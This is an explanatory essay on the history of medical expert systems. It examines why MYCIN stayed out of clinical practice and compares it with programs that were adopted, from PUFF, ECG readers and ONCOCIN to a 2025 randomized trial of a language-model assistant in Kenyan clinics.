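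In *Anticipating the Second Decade*, Shortliffe and Clancey say that the builders of a medical advice program should demonstrate, in order, that doctors need help with the task, that the program performs like an expert, that doctors can use it easily, that they choose to keep using it, that it changes how they treat patients, that the patients benefit, and that the benefit justifies the cost. Shortliffe and Clancey knew of no program that had met all seven standards. Researchers had assessed most programs only on expert performance, and few programs had met even the first standard, showing that doctors needed help. MYCIN had a better claim than most to the first two, because studies had documented poor antibiotic prescribing and specialists had rated its advice highly. Its problems began with the third standard, ease of use.

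### Doctors who were satisfied with their own prescribing

MYCIN's builders came to think that few doctors believed the studies of poor prescribing applied to them. Most seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, so they had little reason to ask a computer. Shortliffe and Clancey distinguish a demonstrated need from a recognized one, and they expected only a recognized need to create demand.

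Experience does not easily correct a doctor's confidence. Suppose a doctor chooses a poor drug for 30 of every 100 patients, but 25 of the 30 recover anyway because their infections were mild or needed no antibiotic. The doctor sees five bad outcomes, some of which would have happened with any drug, and has no obvious way to discover the other 25 poor choices.

MYCIN's builders were also in the wrong place to find users. Physicians at a teaching hospital have specialists nearby and may need less help than others, or may not want it. The builders realized that they were designing the program mainly for doctors outside universities, whom they did not meet every day.

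The explanation that doctors saw little need for MYCIN's advice rests on its builders' impressions, since they had no survey of how doctors rated their own prescribing. Weak demand alone would not have kept MYCIN out of use, because people will read advice they did not ask for if doing so takes no effort. It mattered because using MYCIN took a lot of work. Shortliffe returned to this point in 2019 in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. In much of the world, a computer now writes the first report on an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and a cardiologist checks it. Persuading clinicians to use a program they must operate themselves has been much harder.

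### The time a consultation took

A doctor who wanted MYCIN's advice had to find a free terminal, log on and answer 50 or 60 questions. When many people were using SUMEX, there were annoying pauses between the questions, and a consultation could last 30 minutes or even an hour. Few physicians wanted to type at all. To keep typing to a minimum, the programmers made MYCIN correct obvious spelling mistakes and accept the first few letters of an answer if they were enough to identify it.

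Many of MYCIN's questions were about laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. The group considered connecting those computers to SUMEX but lacked the resources, and it doubted that a research machine could give doctors a reliable service. SUMEX was unexpectedly down 3 to 10 percent of the time in 1974 and 1975, which supports that doubt, since a patient with meningitis cannot wait for a repair. Other hospitals would also have had trouble connecting their computers, because there were no common standards for doing so. In 1991, Shortliffe gave this as one reason why so few medical AI programs were in routine use.

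Adding rules made consultations longer because doctors had to answer more questions. MYCIN needed to cover more infections to be widely useful, but every extension would have given doctors more to type.

MYCIN's users could not volunteer facts about a patient because the program would have had to understand ordinary English, which the group considered too difficult. A program that asks the questions needs to handle only answers of one or two words, and this was a large part of the reason the group chose backward chaining. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher from France, later wrote a program called BAOBAB to let doctors volunteer information at the start, but it never worked well enough for the group to add it to MYCIN.

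Moving MYCIN off SUMEX would have ended the need to share a machine, but the program ran only in Interlisp, a version of LISP, on large computers that hospital wards and doctors' offices did not have. The group had just seen that converting CONGEN, a part of DENDRAL, from Interlisp to another language took a lot of work, even for someone who knew the program intimately. It would have converted MYCIN only if it had been convinced that many people would use the result, which was hard to judge without a version that doctors could run. INTERNIST-I had also started on a large shared machine. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Jack Myers recalls that the Pittsburgh group got access to a PDP-10 in Boston that the National Institutes of Health reserved mainly for drug research, where "we were interlopers".

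The time and effort of using MYCIN come closest to explaining, on their own, why the 1978 version did not enter medical practice. Few doctors would spend an hour at a terminal on a decision they already felt able to make, and those in doubt could telephone a specialist and discuss the case. But a program giving medical advice could be designed to require less time and effort. ONCOCIN, a later program from the same group for planning cancer treatment, took five to seven minutes at the terminal and replaced a form that doctors had been filling in by hand.

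### Keeping the medicine up to date

MYCIN's knowledge base was frozen in 1978, and within five years much of it was out of date. Drug companies had introduced the third-generation cephalosporins, antibiotics that work against a wide range of bacteria and are less toxic than older drugs, and doctors had begun to use them for many common infections. MYCIN could not recommend these drugs because nobody had entered them.

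The new drugs came into use after the group gave up in 1978, so they did not cause that decision. Obsolescence does explain why nobody could use MYCIN unchanged in 1983. A more likely cause of the decision is that Stanton Axline and Victor Yu, physicians who had supplied much of the medical knowledge, were both leaving Stanford when the program needed rules for other infections.

Losing an expert did more damage to MYCIN than losing one author would have done to a textbook. The MYCIN group had no method for reconciling rules from experts who used different concepts. Its best solution was to put one person, whom it called a "czar", in charge of keeping the rules consistent. A successor would have had to learn how several hundred rules worked together before changing them safely.

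Keeping the programs up to date might not have taken much work. The Pittsburgh group had spent about 15 person-years on INTERNIST-I's disease profiles. If each profile needed revision every five years, and a revision took a quarter of the original work, the whole set would require 15 / 4 / 5 = 0.75 person-years a year, which is less than one full-time expert. These assumptions are only illustrative, but they suggest that the amount of work was less of a problem than the need to continue it indefinitely. Research grants end, so the work would have needed a permanent employer, such as a hospital. Without upkeep, either program would eventually have become unsafe, but this cannot explain why doctors did not use MYCIN in 1978, when its rules were still current.

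### Money and the interests of researchers

MYCIN was meant to improve medical practice and to find out how far rules could reproduce expert reasoning. Its developers could not find a single agency that would pay for both. Agencies concerned with medicine wanted finished programs that they could send to hospitals, military bases or even space installations. They concluded from the demonstration on blood infections that such programs would be ready once someone added the other infections, and they seemed to think that copying sentences from textbooks into rules would be enough. Other agencies accepted that the work still needed research, but the developers failed to convince them that it needed medical as well as computer research.

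The group therefore submitted separate proposals. After three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, it received money only for the AI research, from the National Science Foundation and two military agencies. The program's success made it harder to fund, because it is difficult to get a research grant to enlarge something that is already large and works.

MYCIN's builders also acknowledged that, once they had identified weaknesses in its design, they were more interested in correcting them in new programs than in installing the old one. MYCIN and related programs produced six doctoral dissertations, whereas routine maintenance, such as updating a table of antibiotics, would not have earned anyone a doctorate.

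The builders said they might have ignored all of this if they had expected doctors to accept the program. But the two kinds of obstacle are hard to separate. The group gave up the connection to the laboratory computers partly for lack of resources, and it did not convert MYCIN for another machine partly because the work did not interest its members. With a budget and someone assigned to install the program, the group could have removed much of the typing and waiting. The lack of incentives could therefore have kept MYCIN out of practice on its own. A program that needs its builders' constant attention goes out of use when they turn to something else, unless another organization takes it over, and few organizations had a computer that could run MYCIN.

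### What the programs could not do

MYCIN was useful only when a doctor already suspected a blood infection or meningitis, and it did not advise on pneumonia or infected wounds. By the time its builders wrote their retrospective, smaller and cheaper computers could run Interlisp, but the builders still thought these machines too expensive for advice on two kinds of infection.

Even within its subject, MYCIN could make mistakes that no doctor would make. John McCarthy deliberately entered that a culture came from the amniotic fluid of a male patient, and MYCIN accepted this. Amniotic fluid surrounds a baby in the womb, so the statement was impossible, but none of the program's rules or checks caught the error. MYCIN also could not follow a patient whose condition changed from hour to hour.

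Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits criticized rules more generally in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987). They argued that interactions between rules become a bigger problem as a program's subject grows, because new rules interfere with old ones in ways that are hard to foresee and repair. By 1987 nearly all the successes of rule-based programs were outside medicine, in tasks such as finding faults in telephone lines and configuring computers. Schwartz and colleagues thought this was partly because programs for these tasks are useful even if they are often wrong. A telephone company can tolerate a missed fault more easily than a hospital can tolerate a missed diagnosis in a seriously ill patient.

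The interaction of rules does not explain the 1978 decision very well, because after much checking by hand, MYCIN's 500 rules gave advice that specialists accepted about as often as the Stanford faculty's. The criticism applies better to the larger program that MYCIN would have had to become. Narrow coverage would have limited the number of users, but it would not have been enough alone to explain the decision, since a narrow program can still be valuable in the cases it covers.

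INTERNIST-I's limited competence was enough to keep it out of medical practice. Miller and colleagues, who built it, judged it too unreliable for clinical use, and correcting its most common fault required a different design, not just better disease profiles. The program also could not explain its conclusions, so doctors had few ways to trace the source of a wrong diagnosis.

Miller and Masarie (1990) argued in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* that diagnostic programs were not widely used partly because early developers had chosen too ambitious a model of how a computer should help with diagnosis. In that model, the doctor consults the program for a verdict, as if it were an oracle. When Miller and Masarie redesigned INTERNIST-I, they gave the user much more control. This is consistent with the judgment of 1982, because a program that is often wrong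 does less harm if it offers suggestions to a doctor who remains in charge of the reasoning.

### What physicians said they wanted

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, found little sign among physicians of a general hostility to computers, which alone might have explained why medical programs stayed in the laboratory. They sent a questionnaire to doctors who had registered for a two-day course on medical AI at Stanford in August 1980, and to 149 other doctors on the medical school's faculty or in practice nearby. Of the 146 physicians who answered, 85 had registered for the course. Forty-six percent of the respondents had no experience with computers.

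The respondents rated 15 statements about what a consultation program should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table compares some of the average ratings with what MYCIN offered.

| The program should | Average rating | MYCIN |
|---|---|---|
| Explain its decisions to the physician | 1.42 | Displayed its rules, but not why they were true |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 | Needed a terminal connected to SUMEX |
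| Show common sense | 0.75 | Accepted some impossible facts |
| Take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 | Asked 50 or 60 questions |
| Respond to speech and not require typing | 0.26 | Required typing |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 | Chose drugs about as well as specialists |
| Never make a wrong diagnosis | −0.45 | Diagnoses not rated in the meningitis study |

Respondents rated the statement about explanation highest of the 15, and they did not demand perfect accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was. The survey cannot establish this, because most respondents had never used the kind of program they were asked about. MYCIN could explain its advice better than most programs of its time and still did not enter practice, so explanation was not sufficient. In 2019 Shortliffe added that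 clinicians ask for explanations less often once they are used to a program, but want to know that they can get one. They accept computer reports on electrocardiograms without explanations because they can check the recording.

The ratings for effort and typing are surprisingly low if these problems would have led doctors to reject MYCIN. The respondents also thought consultation programs were unlikely to waste their time. They were probably imagining a faster program than the one at Stanford, and might have answered differently after using it for an hour on a SUMEX terminal. The survey supports the builders' account more clearly on access, which had the second-highest rating.

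The sample probably made doctors look more favourable to medical AI than they were. Those who registered for the course had chosen to spend two days learning about the subject, and they had more positive expectations than the second group, only 41 percent of whom replied. Doctors in private practice, the main intended users of programs like MYCIN, were less positive than academics. Teach and Shortliffe write in their recommendations that there is "no reason to assume" a national survey would give markedly different results, but the warning in their note, that they cannot generalize with certainty to the whole country, is better founded.

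The course itself did not make the doctors more accepting, but learning what such programs might do led them to ask for more. Half of the participants filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. Their expectations had hardly changed, while their average demand rating had risen from 0.44 to 0.72.

*Why doctors don't use computers* found that physicians' attitudes affected how much they used a hospital's information system, and suggested that this might be a major reason for the slow spread of computers in medicine. It measured use as well as opinion, which Teach and Shortliffe could not do. Attitudes may therefore have slowed the adoption of computers in hospitals generally, but they cannot have kept MYCIN out of medical practice, because the group stopped before finding out how doctors would respond.

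### Liability and ethics

In popular accounts, fear of lawsuits is often the main reason MYCIN stayed in the laboratory. A patient harmed after a doctor followed a program's advice might sue the doctor, the hospital or the programmers, and in the 1970s nobody knew who would have to pay.

The builders' account in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* opens with a list of barriers: gaps in the knowledge base, difficulty finding money, their own lack of enthusiasm, satisfied prescribers and a poor fit with daily work. The list omits liability, though their retrospective mentions "an element of legal liability" in connection with a program's explanations. A doctor who prescribes a drug without understanding the alternatives may be legally negligent, so a program has to give its reasons. This was an argument for the WHY and HOW commands, which MYCIN already had.

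Shortliffe and Clancey, who both worked on MYCIN, listed legal liability among the practical barriers that the whole field of medical AI still had to overcome, along with connecting programs to patient records and training users. A hospital about to install a program has to consider who will pay for its mistakes, but the Stanford group never reached that stage with MYCIN.

Legal writers of the time expected liability to add to the cost of such programs, but not to prevent their use. Norris and Szabo, in *Removing Some Impediments to Development of America's Third- and Fourth-Generation Health Care* (1981), wrote that a hospital might have to pay damages if it chose or maintained a system carelessly. If computers became common in medicine, it might also have to pay for failing to use one. They thought this second risk was still remote because reliable and inexpensive programs for diagnosis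 and treatment were not yet available. They treated a program's advice much like a laboratory result, which a doctor may use but must still judge. They worried most that if courts held manufacturers responsible for every defect, even where nobody had been careless, insurance might become so expensive that some computer services would disappear.

The legal status of programs that give medical advice remained unsettled for years. Miller, Schaffner and Meisel (1985), in *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs*, still listed it among the open questions. Mortimer (1989), in *Computer-Aided Medicine*, examined whether an expert system is a product or a service. An injured patient has to prove carelessness if it is a service, but may not have to if it is a product. Mortimer also reported that PUFF, the lung-function program built with MYCIN's framework, was in daily use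 at a hospital in San Francisco. Unsettled law was therefore not enough to keep a program out of practice, although misreading a breathing test is usually less dangerous than giving the wrong drug for meningitis.

The physicians in the Stanford survey thought "serious legal and ethical problems" slightly unlikely, rating them 0.32 on a second scale where positive numbers meant an outcome was unlikely. But they thought it more likely than not that programs would increase government control of medicine (−0.26) and that patients would blame the computer for errors (−0.23).

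Some objections were ethical rather than legal. In 1980 the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that artificial intelligence was the "most profoundly depressing" of all ideas about humanity's future, because he feared machines that would do all the thinking. Shortliffe and Buchanan replied that medical programs were assistants, meant to make doctors better at thinking for themselves. Most physicians in the survey did not share Thomas's fear, since they thought consultation programs were unlikely to dehumanize medicine (0.53). Neither ethical objections nor liability appears to have decided whether MYCIN or INTERNIST-I entered medical practice.

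### Good advice or poor programs?

Two general explanations emerged in the 1980s. Shortliffe, who published an editorial titled "Good Advice is Not Enough" in 1982, held that a program could give excellent advice and still be useless to a busy doctor. His remedy was to study how a clinic works and choose a task in which the computer saves time. Schwartz and colleagues thought the advice was not good enough. In their view, the programs captured how experts behave but not why, and only knowledge of how diseases work would let a program handle the many ways diseases appear, develop and affect one another.

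Neither explanation came from a neutral observer, though that does not make either one wrong. Each side recommended the approach it was already working on. Shortliffe's group was building ONCOCIN, and Patil, with Szolovits and Schwartz, had built a program that reasoned about causes.

The view that the programs were not good enough fits INTERNIST-I, whose builders reached the same conclusion in 1982. It missed diagnoses, and a faster terminal would not have fixed that.

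Shortliffe's explanation fits MYCIN better. MYCIN had chosen drugs well in a blinded comparison, and the obstacles to its use were specific and easy to verify. But nobody knows whether its advice would have been as good if hurried doctors had entered the facts themselves. Its builders also conceded that its knowledge was too narrow to justify its cost, which is partly a failure of competence.

Doctors did use PUFF, which reasoned in the same way as MYCIN, but its success is consistent with either explanation because it was both more convenient to use and had an easier task. It could take its data directly from the instruments, so nobody had to answer 50 questions, which fits Shortliffe's explanation. It also dealt with a much smaller subject than most diagnosis, and Schwartz and colleagues named the interpretation of lung-function tests as one of the few limited tasks in which rules had succeeded.

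## Medical programs that were used, and what happened later

PUFF drafted reports interpreting lung tests, which staff at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco already had to write. The hospital's lung laboratory measured how much air a patient's lungs held, how fast the patient could blow it out and how well the lungs passed oxygen into the blood. A specialist compared the measurements with normal values for a person of the same sex, height and weight, then dictated an interpretation.

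According to *PUFF* (Aikins, Kunz and colleagues, 1983), the specialists had been considering a program for several years but found it hard to reduce their criteria to a step-by-step procedure. Rules were easier to write. One rule applies when air flow in the middle of a breath out is 35 to 45 percent of normal, but the patient blows out more than 80 percent of the normal volume. It assigns a certainty factor of 0.5 to the conclusion that the airways are moderately obstructed.

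Like MYCIN, the first version of PUFF ran in Interlisp on SUMEX and required its user to answer questions. This would have been impractical in a busy laboratory, so the group translated the rules into BASIC for a small computer that the hospital owned. The new version read the measurements from a stored file. The hospital's own computer staff could maintain it, so PUFF, unlike MYCIN, had an institution that could keep it in use permanently. The production version eventually grew from 64 rules to 400. But the hospital's program and the research version became incompatible, and a change to one was sometimes hard to make in the other.

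The group developed the rules on 107 cases, stopped changing them, and then tested PUFF on 144 new cases. Two specialists separately interpreted the same 144 cases. One had supplied the program's knowledge, and the other worked at a different medical center. Two diagnoses counted as agreeing if their ratings of the disease's severity were within one degree of each other.

| Comparison | Agreement |
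|---|---|
| PUFF and the specialist who supplied its knowledge | 96% |
| The two specialists | 92% |
| PUFF and the outside specialist | 89% |

The 89 percent is the fairest measure, and it is close to the rate at which the specialists agreed with each other. PUFF's diagnoses also reflected its own expert's habits. PUFF diagnosed poor passage of gas from the lungs into the blood in 52 patients and its expert did so in 53, but the outside specialist did so in only 35.

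The hospital began using PUFF in 1979. By 1983 the program had interpreted over 4,000 cases and was handling about ten patients a day. A specialist checked every report and accepted about 85 percent without changes. Most of the changes to the rest added a comparison with the patient's earlier visits, which PUFF could not make. The 85 percent figure shows that the program saved work, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy than the test, because a busy doctor may sign a draft they would have worded differently.

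### Programs inside instruments

Sholom Weiss and Casimir Kulikowski, who had built the glaucoma program CASNET, later put a program inside a laboratory instrument called a scanning densitometer. The instrument is used with serum protein electrophoresis, which separates the proteins in a patient's blood with an electric field. It measures the separated proteins and draws a curve with peaks that a specialist interprets. In *Developing Microprocessor-Based Expert Models for Instrument Interpretation*, Weiss, Kulikowski and Galen (1981) describe how they developed the rules on a large computer and then translated them automatically into code for the small processor that controlled the instrument. To make this possible, they allowed only three levels of confidence: confirmed, denied and unknown.

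Over six months of work, the program grew from ten possible conclusions, with one rule for each, to 38 conclusions and 82 rules. The project's experts found its interpretations acceptable in all 256 test cases. This perfect score is weaker evidence than PUFF's 89 percent, because the experts judging the program had helped to correct it.

The instrument was the first medical device on the market developed using AI techniques, but sales do not show how many laboratories relied on its interpretations. Altinier, Sarti and colleagues later tested a different program for the same job and wrote in *An expert system for the classification of serum protein electrophoresis patterns* that interpretation still depended totally on expert staff.

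Programs that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) were older and far more widely used. Ginzton and Laks (1987), in *Computer Aided ECG Interpretation*, trace them to a program by H. V. Pipberger, published in 1962 and designed to pick out normal recordings. Fifteen years after that program, computers were reading 4 million ECGs a year in the United States, or 5 percent of the total. Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues report in *Potential Benefits Of A Computer ECG Interpretation System For Primary Care Physicians* that by 1983 computers were reading about 15 percent of some 100 million ECGs.

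So by the second half of the 1970s at the latest, a medical program was in routine, large-scale use. Histories of medical AI often leave it out because its programmers used conventional methods and did not call their work AI. But people need intelligence to read an ECG, and that is all Minsky's definition requires. The claim that medical AI stayed in the laboratory therefore depends partly on which programs people chose to call AI.

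The ECG programs did not match specialists. According to *Automated ECG Report as a Factor in the Clinical Decision Pathway*, the earliest comparison of different programs, in 1976, put their accuracy at about 80 percent and concluded that an experienced physician should check the results. *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms* (Willems, Abreulima and colleagues, 1991) reported a much stronger test, in which nine programs and eight cardiologists interpreted 1,220 recordings from people whose condition doctors had established without using the ECG. The median program was right in 69.7 percent of cases and the median cardiologist in 76.3 percent. For heart attacks affecting the lower wall of the heart, the typical program detected 59 percent and the typical cardiologist 72 percent. The best programs came close to the best cardiologists.

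Hospitals were thus already using programs that did worse than specialists, while nobody was using MYCIN, which had done about as well as specialists in its own test. Expert-level performance was neither necessary nor sufficient for routine use. Doctors can tolerate more mistakes from an ECG program because they can check the recording.

Sixty years after Pipberger's program, doctors still have to check automatic ECG readings. In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, researchers compared automatic readings with their own analysis for 526 patients and found mistakes in well over a third. Most ECGs now get an automatic reading first, and *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* notes that physicians frequently have to change it.

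### ONCOCIN in the cancer clinic

Unlike PUFF and the ECG programs, which got their data from machines, ONCOCIN needed facts that a doctor had just learned by examining a patient. It advised on chemotherapy for patients treated under experimental plans called protocols, which specify the drugs, the doses and when to reduce them. The protocols were already written down, so the Stanford group did not have to get all the knowledge from experts, as it had for MYCIN. It still needed its cancer specialists to say how the program should handle unusual situations.

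The group started designing ONCOCIN in July 1979 by studying how information moved through the clinic. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* describes how the programmers repeatedly revised mock-ups after showing them to people with little computer experience. The screen looked like the paper flow sheet on which doctors already recorded each visit. Doctors entered numbers on a special 21-key pad, laid out like a push-button telephone because everyone had used one. They could fill in the sheet in any order and leave most of it blank. They had to enter only the white cell count, the platelet count and any recent radiation treatment, because these largely determine a safe dose.

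ONCOCIN consisted of two programs that ran at the same time. One handled the screen and passed each answer to the other, which worked out the treatment while the doctor was still typing. This avoided MYCIN's pauses between questions, and the recommendation was usually ready when the doctor finished.

Doctors began using the program in May 1981, on three mornings a week, and soon found faults that the designers had not expected. It interrupted them with requests for facts that were not on the flow sheet. It also required a reason for every change of dose, even when the doctor had only rounded the amount to match pill sizes. The group moved the extra questions to a later part of the sheet and let doctors make small changes without explanation. The doctors also suggested that the program print a progress note for the patient's file. The group added this feature, which saved doctors from dictating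 the note and immediately made the program more popular.

ONCOCIN covered only some protocols and some patients, and it depended on a data manager who trained the doctors and was on hand whenever it was running. After about two years, its builders still called it "an exception to the daily routine" of the clinic.

### What these programs had in common

| Program | Source of the data | Work it replaced | Extent of use |
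|---|---|---|---|
| ECG programs | The recording machine | The first reading of the recording | About 15 million recordings in the United States in 1983 |
| PUFF | The laboratory's computer | Dictating a report | About ten patients a day at one hospital |
| Electrophoresis program | The instrument, plus a few typed items | Writing an interpretation | On sale, but the number of users is unknown |
| ONCOCIN | The doctor, at a terminal | Filling in a flow sheet and dictating a note | Some patients at one clinic |

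Each of the four programs took over work that somebody was already doing. This distinguishes them from MYCIN more clearly than their narrow tasks do, because MYCIN's task was also narrow. Weiss and colleagues thought that getting data straight from an instrument was especially important, because doctors then see the interpretation as an extension of the instrument. But this was not essential, since ONCOCIN was used even though its users had to type. Their typing replaced writing, whereas typing for MYCIN was extra work.

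This comparison includes only programs that succeeded. Other programs may also have replaced paperwork and failed anyway, so the four cases show that saving work could get a program into use, but not how often it did.

### The Leeds program after 1972

The Leeds program for abdominal pain saved doctors no work. They had to fill in a form and wait for the computer, in the hope of making better decisions. The program's history is therefore a better test of whether good advice can change medical practice.

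De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported a trial of 552 patients in which the program's diagnosis was correct in 91.5 percent of cases and the senior clinician's in 81.2 percent. The surgeons also improved during the trial. The proportion of appendices that burst before the operation fell from 36 percent to 4 percent, and surgeons performed far fewer operations in which they found nothing that needed surgery. After the trial closed in August 1972, both figures moved back toward their earlier levels.

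If surgery had simply been getting better, there would have been no relapse after August. Something about the trial must therefore have caused at least part of the improvement, though not necessarily the computer's advice. De Dombal and colleagues suggested that the surgeons had benefited from constant feedback on their own accuracy and from having to describe each patient in the precise terms that the computer required.

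A much larger study followed in the 1980s. By then the program ran on cheap desktop machines such as the Apple IIe, at about £2,500 per hospital, and compared each patient with the records of 6,000 others from 13 countries. Adams and colleagues installed it in eight British centres, where over 250 doctors took part. The study covered 16,737 patients and compared a two-year test period with roughly the year before the system arrived.

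| | Before (4,075 patients) | With the system (12,662 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after tests and consultation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix already burst at operation, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Decision that dangerously delayed surgery or otherwise put life at risk | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Died | 1.20% | 0.92% |

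All the differences except the fall in deaths are far too large to be due to chance. A gap in deaths at least that large would appear about one time in three even if nothing had changed (p = 0.34).

However, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate a program's effect from the effects of other changes over the same period. For example, Whipps Cross Hospital in London supplied 40 percent of the patients in the first period but only 28 percent in the second. If its doctors were less accurate than average, the overall figure would have risen even if no doctor had improved. The change in the mix of hospitals cannot be the whole explanation, because Adams and colleagues found similar trends in each centre.

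Another part of the gain came from doctors recording a diagnosis for more of their patients. A missing diagnosis counted as an error, and the share of patients without one fell from 14 percent to 2 percent. If doctors were right about two-thirds of these additional patients, this alone would add 8 percentage points to their accuracy, out of a total gain of about 20.

### The form, the feedback and the computer

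Adams and colleagues knew that the computer was only one part of what they had introduced. In four of the centres they divided 112 doctors into groups. All the groups used the structured form, but some also used the computer, some received regular feedback on their performance, and some had both.

| Help the doctors received | First diagnosis correct |
|---|---|
| None (before the study) | 45.7% |
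| Form | 56.7% |
| Form and computer | 64.8% |
| Form, computer and feedback | 68% or more in every hospital |

The form alone raised accuracy by 11 points, more than half of the total 19-point gain, and the computer added the other 8. The 8-point figure is the better evidence because it compares doctors working during the same period, and it measures the computer's contribution if the groups were otherwise alike. Adams and colleagues wrote that it would be "facile" to credit the computer with all of the improvement, and thought the whole package had encouraged inexperienced doctors to do the work properly.

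Wyatt (1999) overstated the result in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, writing that the program had halved serious errors and unnecessary operations in 12 hospitals. The study covered eight centres, and its design does not justify giving the program all the credit.

The program was also less accurate than it had been in Leeds. Its most probable diagnosis was correct in 68.2 percent of 5,739 cases, compared with 91.8 percent in the 1971 test. Including the patients whom doctors did not enter because the diagnosis seemed too obvious raises the newer figure to just over 70 percent. Adams and colleagues attributed the weaker results to the doctors' inexperience, since registrars had collected the findings in the original study and more junior doctors did so in theirs. The program calculated its diagnoses from these findings, so their quality limited its accuracy.

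The program did worse still in Scotland. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested it on 6,962 cases at three hospitals. It was right in 48 to 59 percent of cases and an amended version in 56 to 62 percent, while the clinicians were right in 65 percent. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' theorem had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. The figures don't establish this, because a program that is wrong more often than a doctor can still help if it catches mistakes the doctor would have missed. It is also likely to help beginners more than experienced doctors. In the eight-centre study, the junior doctors who had only the form were right 57 percent of the time, so a program that was right 68 percent of the time could have helped them.

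In a separate review, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), Sutton reported that the program was by then "little used". He accepted that patients had done better after hospitals introduced it, but attributed much of the improvement to structured forms and some of it to feedback. He recommended that hospitals concentrate on those.

Results from the eight-centre study may explain why the program did not last. Doctors obtained the computer's advice in about three-quarters of the cases in which they were supposed to, but research assistants ran the program in many of these, and doctors used it themselves in only 44.5 percent. Of the 76 users who answered a questionnaire, 94 percent wanted the program to be more widely available, but 30 percent said it took too long when they were busy. To get the same results after the study, a hospital would have had to keep paying an assistant or persuade busy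 junior doctors to run the program themselves.

### Diagnosis programs in the 1990s

By the early 1990s companies were selling programs that, like INTERNIST-I, covered a large part of internal medicine. In 1994 researchers published a test of four of them: Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-I. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult, real cases. Each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and the researchers compared it with the correct diagnosis and with the experts' own list of reasonable possibilities.

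The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71 percent of the cases, depending on the program. Only 19 to 37 percent of the diagnoses on an average list were relevant, and the programs missed, on average, more than half of the diagnoses that the experts had considered reasonable. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of and judged relevant once they saw them.

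These results suit a program that reminds a doctor of possibilities, as Miller and Masarie had recommended when they gave up the "Greek oracle". But to benefit, the doctor must pick the two good suggestions out of a mostly irrelevant list, and the doctors who need the least help can do this most easily.

By 1998, there were enough trials to compare how such reminders affected what doctors did. Wyatt summarizes a review of 68 randomized trials of computer advice. Programs that advised on treatment or prevention clearly improved practice in 33 of 45 trials (73 percent), but programs for diagnosis did so in only one of five trials.

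Five trials are very few, but the gap is probably not due to chance. Five trials picked at random from these 50 would include at most one success only about 3 percent of the time. The two groups may have differed in other ways. For instance, reminding a doctor to give a vaccination is easier for a program than working out what is wrong with a patient.

Wyatt thought that the early researchers had chosen the wrong problem, because doctors rarely need help with diagnosis. Many patients have a chronic disease that their doctor already knows about, and for others a specific test gives the answer. When one group of physicians got online access to the medical literature, 41 percent of their searches were about choosing a treatment and only 6 percent were about diagnosis. These figures suggest that Wyatt was right, but they count only the help that doctors looked for, and a doctor who is confidently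 wrong about a diagnosis does not look anything up. The figures also suggest that MYCIN's advice on choosing antibiotics met a more common need than INTERNIST-I's diagnoses.

Sometimes the problem was a shortage of resources rather than bad decisions. Wyatt had worked on ACORN, a program that advised an emergency department on patients with chest pain, in the hope of reducing delays and mistakes. It made hardly any difference, because the patients were waiting mainly for beds in the cardiac unit.

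### Language models in the clinic, 2025 and 2026

Several of the old barriers have since disappeared. Many clinics now keep their records on a computer, so the patient's data is already there when the doctor wants advice. Large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, can read notes in ordinary English, which MYCIN could not. If inconvenience was the only thing that kept good advice out of medicine, such programs should now reach doctors and help patients.

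Studies that use written cases suggest that language models can match or exceed clinicians on some diagnostic tasks (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Microsoft's 2025 test used cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, also the source of INTERNIST-I's 19 test cases. Such tests measure correctness but, like MYCIN's meningitis study, leave out examining the patient.

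The best evidence about ordinary care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. Penda's program, AI Consult, works inside the electronic medical record. It sends what the officer types to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displays a warning if something looks wrong. The officer does not have to open another program or ask a question, and can ignore the warning.

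*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the program. Officers who had it made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in the result, carried out the study themselves. Fewer errors also do not necessarily mean healthier patients.

Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomized trial between April and July 2025. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed the patients for 14 days. Both groups used the same electronic record, so the trial isolated the effect of the advice, which the before-and-after comparison of the Leeds program could not do.

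| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Died or went into hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median length of visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The program did not significantly reduce treatment failures. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with it, but officers with AI Consult saw a larger share of the patients at some clinics than at others. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the program, with a plausible range from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The true effect probably lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

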